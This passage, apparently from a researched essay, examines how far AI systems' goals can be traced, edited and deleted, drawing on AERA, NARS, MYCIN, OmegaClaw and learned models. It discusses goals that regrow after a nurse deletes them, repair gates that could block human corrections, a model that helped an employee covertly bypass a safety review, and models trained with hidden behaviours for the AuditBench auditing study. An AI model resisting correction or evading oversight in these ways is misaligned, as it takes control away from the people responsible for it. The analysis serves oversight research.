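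### How much the symbolic part contributes

OmegaClaw's records are useful even if the language model makes every choice. If the agent gives a user old news, a developer can check whether the search request was wrong, the service returned old pages, or the model ignored a newer page. She can find the first two faults by reading the records, and fix them without changing the model. A bare chatbot's transcript would show the answer but might not show the search.

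There is also direct but modest evidence that the results depend on the language model. According to the Fetch.ai guide, some models have trouble with the format of IRC, one of the chat systems OmegaClaw uses, so replies get cut off or go missing. Changing only the model setting can therefore affect whether the user gets a complete answer, even when the MeTTa loop, the skills and the user's request stay the same.

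In the same setting, a developer could give 200 tasks to agents with identical goals and memories but different language models, and count how often their actions differed. She could then keep the model the same, change one goal, and count again. If changing the model altered most of the actions and changing the goal altered few, the goal store would be serving mainly as a record. Goertzel proposes similar comparisons for Hyperon, testing each component alone and in every combination. He would also replace a component with a perfect version. Giving an agent a complete map of a maze, for example, would show whether its trouble lay in its map or its planning. He would not count a very active module as progress if it had no measurable effect.

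Until someone runs such a test, the language model looks like the main influence on what OmegaClaw does next. It selects the skills and directs the reasoning engines, and Goertzel describes the symbolic layer as "thin but real". He finds that the agents have more of a sense of self than ordinary chatbots, but this impression comes from talking to them and doesn't separate the symbolic layer's effect from the model's.

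A readable component that doesn't choose the agent's actions can still matter if it can block them. In one of the test environments that Goertzel plans, an ordinary rule-based program decides what the agent may do, and the learned components cannot grant themselves new permissions. A rule against deleting a user's files would work the same way whatever led the model to propose deleting them. The rule would have to be stored where the agent couldn't edit it, which is hard to ensure for a program designed to rewrite itself.

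## Whether an action can be traced back to its goals

To work backward from a robot's action to the goals behind it, an inspector needs a reasoning trace, a record of the inference steps that led to the action. ASI Alliance claims that OmegaClaw produces "auditable proof trails", which are traces of this kind.

### A command traced to its goal in AERA

One of the clearest examples comes from another architecture, AERA (Auto-Catalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture). *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (Rörbeck, 2022), a master's thesis at Reykjavík University, describes a simulated robot arm controlled by AERA. The arm starts out holding a cube, and its goal is to move a sphere to a certain position. Its three commands are move, grab and release.

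AERA stores what it has learned as many very small models, each linking a cause to an effect. One model predicts that after a "grab" command, the hand will be attached to an object. Another restricts the first to cases where the hand is empty and in the same position as the object. AERA runs these models forward to predict what will happen, and backward from a goal to find the actions that would achieve it.

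Working backward produces a short chain:

- goal: the sphere is at position 15
- subgoal: the hand is at position 0
- command: move the hand by −25

Judging from the numbers, the hand was at position 25 and the sphere was presumably at 0. Someone watching might wonder why the hand went straight past position 15, where the sphere was meant to go. The chain shows that the hand first had to fetch the sphere.

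A developer could also test the chain by changing the goal. If she set it to position 20 and ran the program again, the arm should still begin by moving −25, because it has to fetch the sphere either way, but it should then carry the sphere 20 units instead of 15. If she removed the goal, AERA would have no goal to derive the command from. Rörbeck wants explanations to be testable in this way. If someone says that a door didn't open because it was locked, another person can unlock it and try again. Rörbeck doesn't report such a test on the arm.

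A chain like this shows how the command served the goal, but not why AERA chose it over the alternatives. At each time step, AERA simulates several courses of action and commits to the most promising one. According to research that Rörbeck reviews, people who want an explanation usually want to know why someone did one thing rather than another. A developer could look for the rejected options in AERA's visualizer, which displays its models, predictions and simulations, but would also need to know how AERA ranked them.

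### Rörbeck's requirements and verdicts

Rörbeck uses the arm in a larger argument about which architectures could explain themselves without human help. He defines an explanation as a compact description that refers to causes, where different causes would have led to a different outcome. To produce one, he argues, a system must be able to:

- process causal knowledge
- inspect, evaluate and modify its own knowledge
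- estimate how confident it should be in everything it has learned
- reason from its knowledge and its current input.

Rörbeck then compares four architectures. In Soar, he thinks it would be easy to link an action to the rules that produced it, but quite difficult to trace where those rules came from and how they became connected to preferences for certain actions. Reinforcement learning leaves little that an explanation could use, as with the delivery robots and their preferences for the stairs. Debrief, an explanation program for Soar agents, stores an agent's states during a simulation and answers questions afterward. It can also rerun the simulation with some states changed to find the causes of an action. Rörbeck objects that Debrief can't explain actions while the agent is still performing them. That matters for a system meant to learn from its own explanations, but later answers could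 work well for an accident investigator.

He sets LIDA aside because its design is too complex for the scope of his thesis and puts little emphasis on examining its own knowledge. Neither reason establishes that nobody could trace a LIDA agent's action.

Rörbeck then compares NARS and AERA more closely, and the comparison favors AERA. NARS can answer questions about what leads to what. The gardener could ask her robot what leads to moist soil, and it might answer that a full rain barrel does. However, Rörbeck points out that a NARS statement isn't necessarily causal. The closest NARS comes to a causal statement is that one event follows another, and such a statement gains support whenever the second event occurs after the first. A robot that heard a rooster crow before every sunrise could become confident that crowing leads to sunrise. AERA's models separate the conditions in which a cause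 operates, such as the presence of oxygen, from the cause itself, such as lighting a match. Rörbeck finds no such separation in NARS.

He considers neural networks "interpretable" at best, because people have to examine them with outside tools. This conclusion follows partly from his definitions. An inspector who gets a correct answer about why a system acted may not care whether the system or a separate tool produced it, so his requirements are stricter than she needs.

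Rörbeck's verdict on AERA rests on thin evidence, a single small simulated task in which a developer could check the whole chain by eye. He mentions that AERA has learned to take part in a simulated television interview by watching two people talk, and tracing one of its remarks there would have been a much harder test. He didn't ask any users to predict what the arm would do or to find a fault in it. He writes that AERA could conceivably learn to explain itself if it had that goal, but this is a prediction about a later version. Kristinn Thórisson, one of AERA's designers, supervised the thesis, and Wang and Hammer, who both work on NARS, were co-advisers. The committee page lists "No Examiner". The three advisers knew the systems well, but each had an interest in at least one of the two finalists.

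### What a NARS record keeps and drops

When the gardener asks about moist soil, she gets a general belief. To find out why the robot filled the barrel on Tuesday, she needs the history of a particular goal, and NARS keeps part of that history.

Each statement in NARS has a list of serial numbers that records the evidence behind it. Every input gets a number when it arrives, and when the system derives a new statement from two others, it merges their lists. The lists are mainly there to prevent the system from counting the same evidence twice. Before it pools two values for a statement, it checks whether their lists share a number. If they do, the evidence isn't independent, and the system doesn't pool the values.

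An inspector can use the same list. If the gardener's goal of healthy plants was input number 1, and the number 1 appears in the record for the full barrel, then her goal contributed to the robot's desire to fill it. The other numbers identify the observations that contributed. But the list doesn't show which rules the system applied, their order, or the intermediate goals, so two quite different chains of reasoning from the same inputs could leave the same list.

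The list also has a maximum length, because long lists use memory and slow the comparison. Suppose the limit is ten numbers, and the program merges two lists by taking a number from each in turn until it has ten. If the other list goes first every time, the number for the gardener's goal moves from first place to second, then to fourth and eighth, and the next merge drops it from the list. The ten numbers attached to the desire for a full barrel could then all refer to observations of soil and rain, and an inspector would see no sign that a person had asked for anything. A longer limit would only delay this.

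Dropping numbers can also make the robot more confident than it should be. If two lists once had a number in common and one of them has lost it, the robot will treat overlapping evidence as independent.

A simple remedy is for the developer to have the program write every inference step to a file as it runs. Wang's concern about limited time and memory doesn't apply to a file the system never reads. A robot might take about eight million steps in a day, which at 200 bytes each would need less than two gigabytes. The inspector could then use the file to see that the robot had derived its barrel goal from the goal of moist soil, and that goal from the goal of healthy plants, even if, after goal alienation, the robot itself no longer kept the connection.

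### What MYCIN's rules left out

Even a complete record of inference steps would contain only what the system represents as steps. Builders of expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, encountered this limit decades ago. MYCIN, one of the best known, advised physicians on infections. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) describes his attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules.

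MYCIN could trace its questions to its goals, much as AERA can trace a command. In one consultation, the program prompts the user to say whether the patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defenses). The user types WHY and learns that the answer will help determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up the goal of determining whether Smith has received corticosteroids, and a third brings up the goal of identifying the organisms causing his meningitis. Each answer cites a numbered rule that a physician could read.

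But Clancey found that much of MYCIN's method was not in the wording of any rule. The rule about alcoholism, for example, has five conditions:

- the infection is meningitis
- the evidence is only circumstantial
- the meningitis is bacterial
- the patient is over 17
- the patient is an alcoholic.

The order of these conditions makes no logical difference, but it mattered in practice because MYCIN checked them from first to last. The rule's writers put meningitis before bacterial meningitis so that the program would work from general diagnoses to specific ones, as a physician might. They put age before alcoholism so that it wouldn't ask about a child's drinking. No rule stated either reason, so the program couldn't give them when someone typed WHY.

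The order of the rules, unlike the order of the conditions within them, had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only when someone had entered each rule. In one consultation, it asked about neurosurgery, then crowded living conditions, then alcohol, and got to burns several questions later. Because nothing in the rules showed which order was deliberate, a student might have looked for medical reasoning in that sequence, or decided that order never mattered and missed the strategy in the conditions.

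The rules also didn't include the reasons behind them. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth. A physician who knows this can decide to break the rule when an infection might kill the child. Someone who has only the rule, or a trace that cites it, can't tell how serious an exception would be.

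Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge in a new program, NEOMYCIN, which states its strategy in separate rules, such as "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." They needed many hours with the people who wrote the old rules to work out what those rules were for. They could make the strategy readable only because the people who knew it were still available. If a robot developed an unstated strategy of its own, there would be no author to ask.

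AERA's arm does better than MYCIN on this point because a reader can find the conditions that determine the order of its actions. The hand moves before it grabs because a model includes the condition that the hand must be where the object is. For other systems, a developer could test for the problem by shuffling the stored goals and rules and running the program again. If the behavior changed, the order would be influencing the system in a way that no goal described.

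### Who the trace is for

Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) make a similar complaint about traces in general in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, a later survey from Ericsson Research. They report that the first expert systems listed the rules that led to a decision but gave too little information about general goals and strategy. Later systems were designed to show their strategy, and some also to take account of what the user already knew. Čyras and colleagues still think that modern reasoning systems can hardly be called explainable "just by virtue of being symbolic", although they speculate that such systems are easier to understand at first sight than machine learning.

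They also distinguish the questions people may want an explanation to answer: why a system reached a result, why it didn't reach a different one, or how to change the system to get a better one. Their running example is a telephone network that must deliver data within 25 milliseconds. If a program looks for a new route and finds none, a trace would list the routes it tried. A short list of requirements that can't all be met together would be more useful to an engineer, with a suggestion about which to relax, such as allowing the data to pass through more stops.

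The right answer also depends on who is asking. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) write in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* that traces from expert systems typically ignored the user's situation. In their example, a system recommends an unusual treatment. The physician may want to know which feature of the patient's condition led to it, the patient may need a basic account of the illness, and a hospital administrator may want to check for bias. A single trace could contain the information all three need and still not answer any of their questions well.

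Some designers still show users the trace itself. *Explaining Explaining*, by Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, demonstrates two simulated robots, a ground vehicle and a drone, that help a man called Danny find his lost keys. On-screen panels show how the robots interpreted his request, what is on their agenda and what they are "thinking". Before it starts searching, the ground vehicle needs to know the object's type, its appearance and where Danny last saw it. The panel shows that it already has the type, which explains why it asks him only about the other two.

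The panels are easy to follow, but they leave out the parts that use machine learning, including how the robots move and how they search a space. If the drone missed the keys under the bed, the panels would show that it had searched the bedroom and found nothing, but probably not why it had missed them. The robots also reason in a formal language, and the program translates their "thoughts" into English for the viewer. Nirenburg and colleagues argue that explanations will earn people's trust, but they report no test with users.

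Looking back on his work in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) came to doubt that a system could be transparent in itself. He wrote that a design's transparency depends on the practices of the community that uses it. A specialist in infections and a first-year student could understand the same rule to quite different degrees. He wished he had given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to find clinical cases where it failed and explain why. That would have tested whether they understood the program as well as whether they could read its rules.

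He had also become more cautious about making everything explicit. Replacing a loose rule, such as asking general questions first, with the exact conditions for using it requires someone to supply many more facts. The program may then fail to apply the rule where it would have helped.

### Asking users about goals and beliefs

Researchers have asked users about belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which store beliefs and goals explicitly. Much of this work concerned training. Suppose a student paramedic practices with a virtual colleague who suddenly goes back to the ambulance. The program could explain this with a goal ("to fetch the oxygen"), a belief ("the patient's lips were blue") or a more general goal ("to help her breathe"). All three may be true and recorded in the trace, so someone has to decide which to show.

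Harbers and colleagues, in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (2010), compared four ways of making that choice. They asked 20 people acting as trainees which explanations they considered most useful, and used the answers to discuss which type to give in which conditions. Broekens and colleagues, in *Do You Get It?* (2010), used three ways of generating explanations to test whether different kinds of action need different kinds of explanation. They also relied on people's ratings.

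A complete trace doesn't guarantee a good explanation. According to the slides for *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, an explanation taken directly from the agent's own reasoning requires no extra material from the designer, but it may not be a good one. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, by Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, therefore treats explanation as something to plan for when designing the agent.

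However, asking trainees which explanation is most useful measures their preference, and people may prefer an explanation that gives them a false idea of how the agent works. To measure understanding, the researchers could have asked the student paramedic what her colleague would do if the oxygen were already beside the patient. A student who understood that he had gone to fetch the oxygen would predict that he would stay. Comparing the scores of students who had seen the explanation first with those of students who had not would show how much it helped.

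The first study was also too small to settle which kind of explanation an agent should give. If 12 of 20 people chose the same explanation, the share of a larger population who would choose it could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The results can still suggest which explanations are worth testing further.

### Large rule sets and small networks

All of these examples involve short traces. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argues that a large set of rules can be harder for a person to follow than a small neural network. A network with two inputs, three units in the middle and one output has 13 adjustable numbers, and a student could work out its answer by hand. MYCIN had 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis alone, and many depended on the results of others.

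The student might calculate all of the network's answers correctly without learning what its three middle units respond to, whereas a reader of one MYCIN rule at least learns what that rule is about. But Lipton's point still counts against assuming that a system is easy to understand because each of its parts is. An inspector who could follow any single rule might still be unable to predict what all 40 rules would do together.

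Defenders of explicit architectures can reply that nobody has to read the whole trace, because a program could start from one action and select only the steps that led to it. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, answer questions from a robot's users with methods that programmers already use to debug agents with explicit goals. Yan, Burattini and colleagues, in *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems*, propose explanations at several levels, so that an engineer looking for a bug can see more detail than a user.

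This is a good reply when the chain behind an action is short, as AERA's was, with only two links. But the number of steps can grow quickly if each conclusion rests on two premises that the system also derived. A chain five levels deep could involve 31 inference steps, and one ten levels deep 1,023. The program could hide the lower levels until someone asked for them, but the inspector would have to guess which ones contained the mistake.

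Filtering also works only if the program recorded the reason being sought. If the robot's log contains the step from moist soil to the full barrel, a filter can pick it out from eight million others. No filter could have found MYCIN's reason for checking age before alcoholism, because the program contained no record of it. Filtering therefore addresses Lipton's objection about size better than Clancey's objection about what the rules leave out.

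### Comparing systems that are equally capable

Comparisons between readable and unreadable systems are also often unfair because the readable system can do much less. A three-step chain in a robot arm may be easier to follow than a language model with billions of weights, but some of that difference may come from the difficulty of the tasks. To find out how much comes from the design, researchers would have to inspect two systems that do the same job about equally well.

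OpenNARS for Applications (ONA) is a version of NARS built for efficient, real-time use. In 2023, Ali Beikmohammadi and Sindri Magnússon compared it with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, on a set of simulated tasks. They found the two broadly competitive, with ONA doing particularly well where chance affected the outcome. They compared the systems' performance, but not how easily a person could inspect them.

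Q-learning doesn't need a neural network. In its simplest form, it keeps a table with a number for each action in each situation. For a robot that can move in four directions on a board of 16 squares, the table has 64 numbers. An inspector can read all of them and predict what the robot will do on any square by finding the highest of four numbers, except when the robot makes an occasional random move to explore. Coverage is therefore nearly complete, but no goal is readable. The inspector can see that the robot moves left on the sixth square, but not where it is trying to go.

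With ONA, the inspector could read that the robot's goal was to reach the far corner, and could look up its beliefs about which moves lead there. To predict its next move, she would also have to consider the confidence assigned to each belief and which beliefs ONA would process. On a task this small, she might well predict the Q-learning robot more accurately but understand the ONA robot better.

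The result could change on harder tasks. When there are too many situations to list in a table, designers usually replace it with a neural network, which is too large to read. ONA's memory would also grow, and its traces would get longer. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly each system becomes harder to inspect as tasks get harder.

A fair experiment would train both systems until they succeeded equally often. Two groups of people would then predict moves in situations they hadn't seen, one group for the ONA robot and the other for the learned one. The researchers would have to check people's reasons as well as their predictions, because faulty reasoning can produce a correct result. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) illustrates the difference with a set of reasoning problems translated into Narsese, the formal language of NARS. ONA runs each translation for 20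 cycles, and a problem stays in the set only if the resulting label matches the known answer.

This check catches many bad translations, but it would miss one that reached the right label by a wrong route. Different results can also get the same label. A problem counts as "Uncertain" both when ONA returns no answer within the 20 cycles and when it returns a frequency in the middle range. In the first case ONA may have run out of time, while in the second it found mixed evidence. An inspector would need ONA's output to tell the two cases apart.

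## What happens when people change or delete a goal

Suppose an inspector traces a robot's mistake to one of its goals. If the goal is explicit, she can change it by editing its entry in the goal store. Whether the edit works, and for how long, depends on what else the robot has built around the goal.

### Edits in OpenCog and MicroPsi

If a developer raised the goal's strength from 0.6 to 1.0, the care-home robot would not try harder to please people. Strength measures how well the goal is satisfied, not its priority, and the robot would recalculate it the next time it counted smiles.

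She could raise the goal's short-term importance instead. Rent would lower it again unless the goal earned wages, so she might have to keep raising it or change the rules for wages.

The effect of replacing the condition behind the goal should last longer. The developer could replace the share of smiling faces with the share of residents who say they are content, and the robot would use the new measure from the next evaluation. But its links between tea and the goal, and its rule about when to offer tea, would still reflect months of pursuing smiles, and the robot would keep using them until new experience changed them.

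In MicroPsi, a developer can change the weight of a need. For example, suppose the steam-driven robot is walking to the spring with an urge of 0.50 for water and a selection threshold of 0.02. If both needs have a weight of 1, the robot turns back for fuel once its tank falls below 0.48. If the developer lowers the weight for fuel to 0.8 and the other values stay the same, the robot keeps walking until the tank falls below 0.35.

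That edit is precise, but it changes when the robot looks for fuel, not where. If the hazelnut bush belongs to a neighbor, the developer has to weaken the links that lead to the bush, or let the robot learn that going there ends badly, to keep the robot away. Setting the weight to zero would also keep the robot from going to the bush, but the robot would eventually run out of fuel.

### Contrary evidence in NARS

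A user corrects NARS by giving it more input. According to Wang's course notes, *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, the system uses revision to combine a new goal with the event's existing desire value. An instruction to stop therefore counts as further evidence and doesn't overwrite the first instruction.

Suppose that in September the gardener decides to let her tomato plants die back. She originally entered the goal of healthy plants with a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9. When k is 1, that amounts to nine units of evidence, all favorable. She now enters the same goal with a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 0.9, which adds nine unfavorable units:

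- all evidence: w = 9 + 9 = 18
- frequency: f = 9 / 18 = 0.5
- confidence: c = 18 / 19 ≈ 0.95
- expectation: e = 0.95 × (0.5 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.5

*NARS as an AGI*, a set of notes on the system, explains that revision averages the frequencies of its two inputs but always produces a higher confidence than either had. The robot is now more confident than before, but its evidence is evenly divided, so it is indifferent to the plants' health rather than opposed to it.

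Indifference suits the tomatoes. It would be too weak for a goal such as having the gas valve open, because the robot might still open the valve for the sake of some other goal. How far a correction goes depends on the confidence that the user gives it:

| Confidence of the contrary input | Units against | Resulting frequency | Resulting expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
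| 0.99 | 99 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

With the settings used earlier (p at 0.9 and t at 0.2), even the first row is enough to stop the robot from pursuing healthy plants directly. The last row would make it opposed, so it would treat healthy plants as working against its goals as a whole, which isn't what the gardener meant. To choose the right row, she has to know how much evidence the robot already has.

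A developer with access to the memory could delete the entry instead, but this correction may be less durable. Suppose the robot also has the goal of pleasing the gardener, entered with the same numbers, and believes that healthy plants please the gardener, with frequency and confidence both 0.9. After a deletion, it can derive the goal of healthy plants again, with an expectation of 0.79, and resume pursuing it. After the contrary input, the same derivation is combined with 18 units of existing evidence and raises the expectation only to 0.55, which is too low to pass the test.

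### Derived goals that stay active

Neither edit changes the goals that the robot has already derived. NARS processes those goals independently, so the desires for moist soil and a full barrel keep their values after the gardener's correction. A full barrel also serves the robot's goals of a clean path and a full birdbath.

| Event | Expectation before | Expectation after | Score on the test (must exceed 0.2) |
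|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy plants | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Moist soil | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Full barrel | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The robot therefore goes on watering plants that it no longer has a reason to keep alive. It might derive the goal of moist soil again from the corrected parent, this time with a frequency of 0.45 and a confidence of 0.38. But the old and new values both rest partly on the gardener's first input, so NARS wouldn't pool them. When there are two competing answers about how true a statement is, NARS selects the one with the higher confidence. If a program treats desires the same way, it will keep the old value, which has a confidence of 0.73.

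The gardener could also enter a contrary goal for moist soil. At her usual confidence of 0.9, the expectation of the moist-soil goal would fall to 0.23 and the robot would treat moist soil as undesirable, which would be bad for any lettuces in the same bed.

Some leftover goals should disappear without her help as NARS removes low-priority items. But *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the book that contains Wang's chapter on goals, predicts that a system will gradually develop a fairly stable set of long-term goals, which forms part of its "personality". A single correction leaves more of that set unchanged the longer the robot has run.

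### Adopting a goal and possessing one

Goertzel regards this kind of persistence as the mark of really having a goal. *Goals That Grow Back* (July 2026) proposes a thought experiment in which someone takes an AI system that seems to value honesty and deletes the goal atom or prompt line that states the value. If the goal is then gone, the system had only adopted it. If the system's own inference, memory and self-repair produce a roughly equivalent goal, the system possesses it, provided that the new goal again controls behavior and isn't just a return of the words.

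He places a stable goal between one that is merely stored and one that a system possesses. A goal is stable if the system's deliberate changes to itself don't lead the system away from that goal. This middle grade builds on the earlier *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024), which proposed goals about how a system's goals may change, some to keep them stable and others to control how fast they evolve. Possession extends stability to changes that the system merely undergoes, such as damage and forgetting.

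His main comparison is with people. A person's honesty affects what she notices and what she remembers about past lies, rather than being stored as a sentence in her head, so it could survive the loss of any one part. He also mentions kittens that recover sight after losing much of their visual cortex. Their recovery shows that brains can regain abilities, but it is weaker evidence that brains would regain a particular value.

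Whether a system has a goal also relates to how the stored goal affects its behavior. If someone deletes the entry and the behavior soon returns, the entry had at most a temporary effect. An inspector could read such a goal easily and still have little control over the behavior.

The definition also has problems. Goertzel calls a possessed goal an attractor, a state that a system tends to return to after a disturbance. Francis Heylighen, a philosopher of complex systems, similarly defines goal-directedness as convergence to an attractor. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) recounts that Heylighen excludes a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, because few people would say that the ball has a goal. The study, which examines self-maintaining patterns in a computer simulation, leaves open whether a general measure of goal-directedness could rest on attractors alone. Goertzel also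 requires that a goal control behavior. This excludes a file that a backup program restores but nothing reads, but it doesn't clearly exclude a working goal that a programmer's script restores every night.

Goertzel also says that reinforcement-learning agents adopt their goals rather than possess them, because someone could swap the reward formula without changing the network's architecture. Hammer (2022) likewise describes the goal in reinforcement learning as usually fixed and represented as a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. But if someone deleted the formula after training, the trained behavior would continue, so the agent seems closer to possessing its goal than Goertzel allows.

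### How a deleted goal would grow back

The plan for Hyperon and OmegaClaw gives each core value its own region of the knowledge graph. The region holds the statement of the value, the memories the program learned it from, the judgments that support it and the links through which it affects decisions. Under the repair rules, the program derives the statement again if it is missing but the memories survive, and reconnects the statement if it has lost its links to decisions.

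Goertzel describes a dial that reads zero when the goal is secure and rises as parts go missing or lose their connections. A system possesses the goal only if its ordinary operation lowers the dial again and damage raises it only in proportion to the amount of damage. Suppose the program can repair three items a night. If wear and editing damage two items a day, the dial returns to zero by morning. If they damage four, the dial rises by one each day, and the system may eventually lose the goal even though no single day's damage looks serious.

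Repair also competes with the system's other processes for computing time. Goertzel points out that an attacker could therefore remove a goal without editing it directly, by denying the repair process the time it needs. He would guarantee repair a minimum share. A developer would need to be able to suspend that guarantee to remove a bad goal.

### Whether anyone has tested it

Goertzel claims that OmegaClaw systems can possess goals, because the goals they pursue pervade their long-term memory and guide what they do. He thinks his OpenClaw agents possess goals to a much lesser degree, because their memory has less influence. These are a designer's impressions of his own agents, and the experiments have been proposed but not yet run.

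The proposed experiments would run on copies of an agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Researchers would delete the goal's statement, erase supporting memories or cut the links to action, then record whether the goal returned and how fast. Goertzel uses the term "regenerative depth" for the amount of damage a value can take and still recover. He would leave a few kinds of damage out of the measurement, then check whether the measured depth predicted the system's recovery from those too. He writes that a single agent with one monitored value would provide the first such measurement in the system's history, and that experiments will follow "soon". No results appear to be public as of early October 2026.

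The experiment would need a control for the language model. If researchers deleted "be honest" and the agent wrote it down again a day later, the idea might have come from the model's training text and not from the agent's memory. To check, they could run a second copy that had never had the goal and see whether it wrote the same thing. They could also use a goal that no model is likely to suggest unprompted, such as always listing sources in order of length. If that goal came back only in agents that had pursued it for weeks, Goertzel's explanation would be much more plausible.

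### When the goal is a bad one

Suppose the care-home robot runs on this design. During a flu outbreak, the staff give it the goal of keeping residents in their rooms after eight. For a month it leads people back from the corridor, and the nurses thank it. When the outbreak ends, a nurse deletes the goal. The robot still has its memories of that month, so a repair rule derives the goal from them, and by the weekend the robot is leading residents back to their rooms again.

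The same rule would be valuable if a disk error had deleted the goal of calling a nurse when someone falls. A robot that lost that goal unnoticed could be more dangerous than one that was slow to accept a correction. Regrowth protects a goal equally whether a nurse or a disk error deletes it, because the dial measures how far the system has moved from its present goal, and both deletions move it in the same way. A reader commenting on Goertzel's post raises this objection, warning that a deeply possessed value could restore itself after a correction as if it had been damaged.

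Goertzel objects to goal changes that happen by accident or without supervision, but he doesn't want goals to be permanent. *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* leaves decisions about revising a system's motives to people. His design also includes a gate that vets deliberate changes. The gate compares the size of a change with the system's capacity for repair, and refuses changes while the system is still recovering from earlier damage. If corrections by people had to pass the same gate, it might block them when a malfunctioning robot most needed them.

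One remedy would be to make the repair process check a list of retired goals before restoring anything, and to store that list where the robot couldn't edit it. The check would have to catch rewordings too, since the goal might return as "residents are safest in their rooms in the evening". Replacing the goal may work better than deleting it. The nurse could enter "residents may go where they like" and have a developer reconnect the old memories to it, so that the repair rules would rebuild the new goal.

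### Cleaning up the rest

Defenders of explicit goals could reply that a developer can also remove the memories and derived goals, because they are data she can search for. She couldn't search a neural network's weights in the same way.

In the garden robot, she would first delete the goals that came only from the tomatoes. The goal of a full barrel is harder to correct, because three reasons support it and she should remove only one. OpenNARS keeps the separate desire values after merging them, so she could subtract the tomatoes' share and recalculate. The barrel's expectation would fall from 0.74 to 0.72 and its score from 0.22 to 0.19, just under the threshold, so the robot would stop filling it. This works only if she can tell which share came from the tomatoes. If the evidence lists no longer include the gardener's input, she would need an outside log.

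Next, she would have to deal with the learned procedures. A rule for leading residents out of the corridor may not mention the curfew, and the robot may also use the rule for other things, such as helping people who are lost. In an OmegaClaw agent, she would also have to deal with the history file, since a memory search could put the old request back into the prompt. Erasing the file would destroy evidence that an investigator might want later, but she could move it to an archive that the agent can't read.

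She could ask the agent to find the remaining traces, but Max Botnick's audit of its own beliefs suggests that she shouldn't rely on the answer. In the conversation Goertzel reports, Max said its scheduled check compared its memories with the episodes they came from, but didn't look for contradictions between beliefs in different contexts. A curfew deleted from the goal store but still assumed in the robot's evening schedule is that kind of contradiction.

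The deletion experiment could help here if she ran it for the opposite purpose. She could clean a copy of the robot, run it through a few simulated weeks of evenings, and see whether it started leading residents back to their rooms. If it did, she could use the log to find which memory or rule the goal had grown from, remove that, and try again. If it didn't, the result would cover only the situations in the simulation.

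Restoring a copy of the robot from before the outbreak would avoid the search. But the robot would lose everything else it had learned since, including the names of new residents and any corrections the staff had made. If the goal had been there from the first day, no copy without it would exist.

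## How far goals can be read out of learned systems

Suppose the care-home robot ran on a language model, and the curfew was a line in its system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation. A nurse could find and delete that line as easily as a goal atom. But the robot might still lead residents to their rooms, because training might have left a similar habit in the network that no line of text describes.

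### Prompts and specifications as goals

A line in a prompt can be an explicit goal, because it is distinct and the program reads and uses it. A developer can test its causal role by deleting it and rerunning the request. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this kind of test in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Their program, CHIVE, gives a language model the same prompt 30 times and looks for unexpected behavior in the replies. It then edits the prompt and measures how often the behavior still occurs.

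In one case, a model invented a file name when the file it needed was missing. The system prompt contained a rule to reply with "NO other text", and without that rule the model reported the missing file. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review. Karvonen and colleagues traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". They picked both cases by hand, so these don't show how often prompts cause this kind of unintended behavior.

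Anyone could read these two lines, but few readers would have predicted how each affected behavior. A reviewer could trace OpenCog's goal of pleasing people to the formula for counting smiles. The word "bold" in a prompt has no such formula, and its effect depends on what the network learned about boldness in training.

McDermott worried that suggestive names would mislead people reading a program, and they can also mislead a model reading one. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model explaining a short program in which a function had two inputs called "max" and "min". The model gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

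Prompts can also leave out most of what matters about a model's behavior. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The system prompt identified each model only as PRISM-4 from Nexus Research, an invented company, so reading it would have revealed none of these behaviors.

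A developer may also write a specification, a document that sets out how its models should behave. If the developer uses it only in training, the finished network may not contain it, just as it may not contain a reward formula. The company that offers a model to the public may add other policies. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such policies can change a model's behavior independently of the underlying network. Its method compares a model's answers with those of similar models, so it needs no access to prompts or weights. It can confirm a suspicion about one subject but can't list everything a provider has changed.

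### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers can look at a network's internal activity to find goals that nobody wrote down. Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a board of 64 squares. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned by reinforcement, and its designers gave it no planning procedure or model of what its moves would do.

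Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues tested whether these numbers could be used to predict what the agent would do. For each square, they used a linear probe to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. The probe has a set of weights for each possible answer (up, down, left, right or never). For each answer, it multiplies the 32 numbers by that answer's weights and adds up the results, then it picks the answer with the highest total. A second probe predicted the agent's own movements in the same way.

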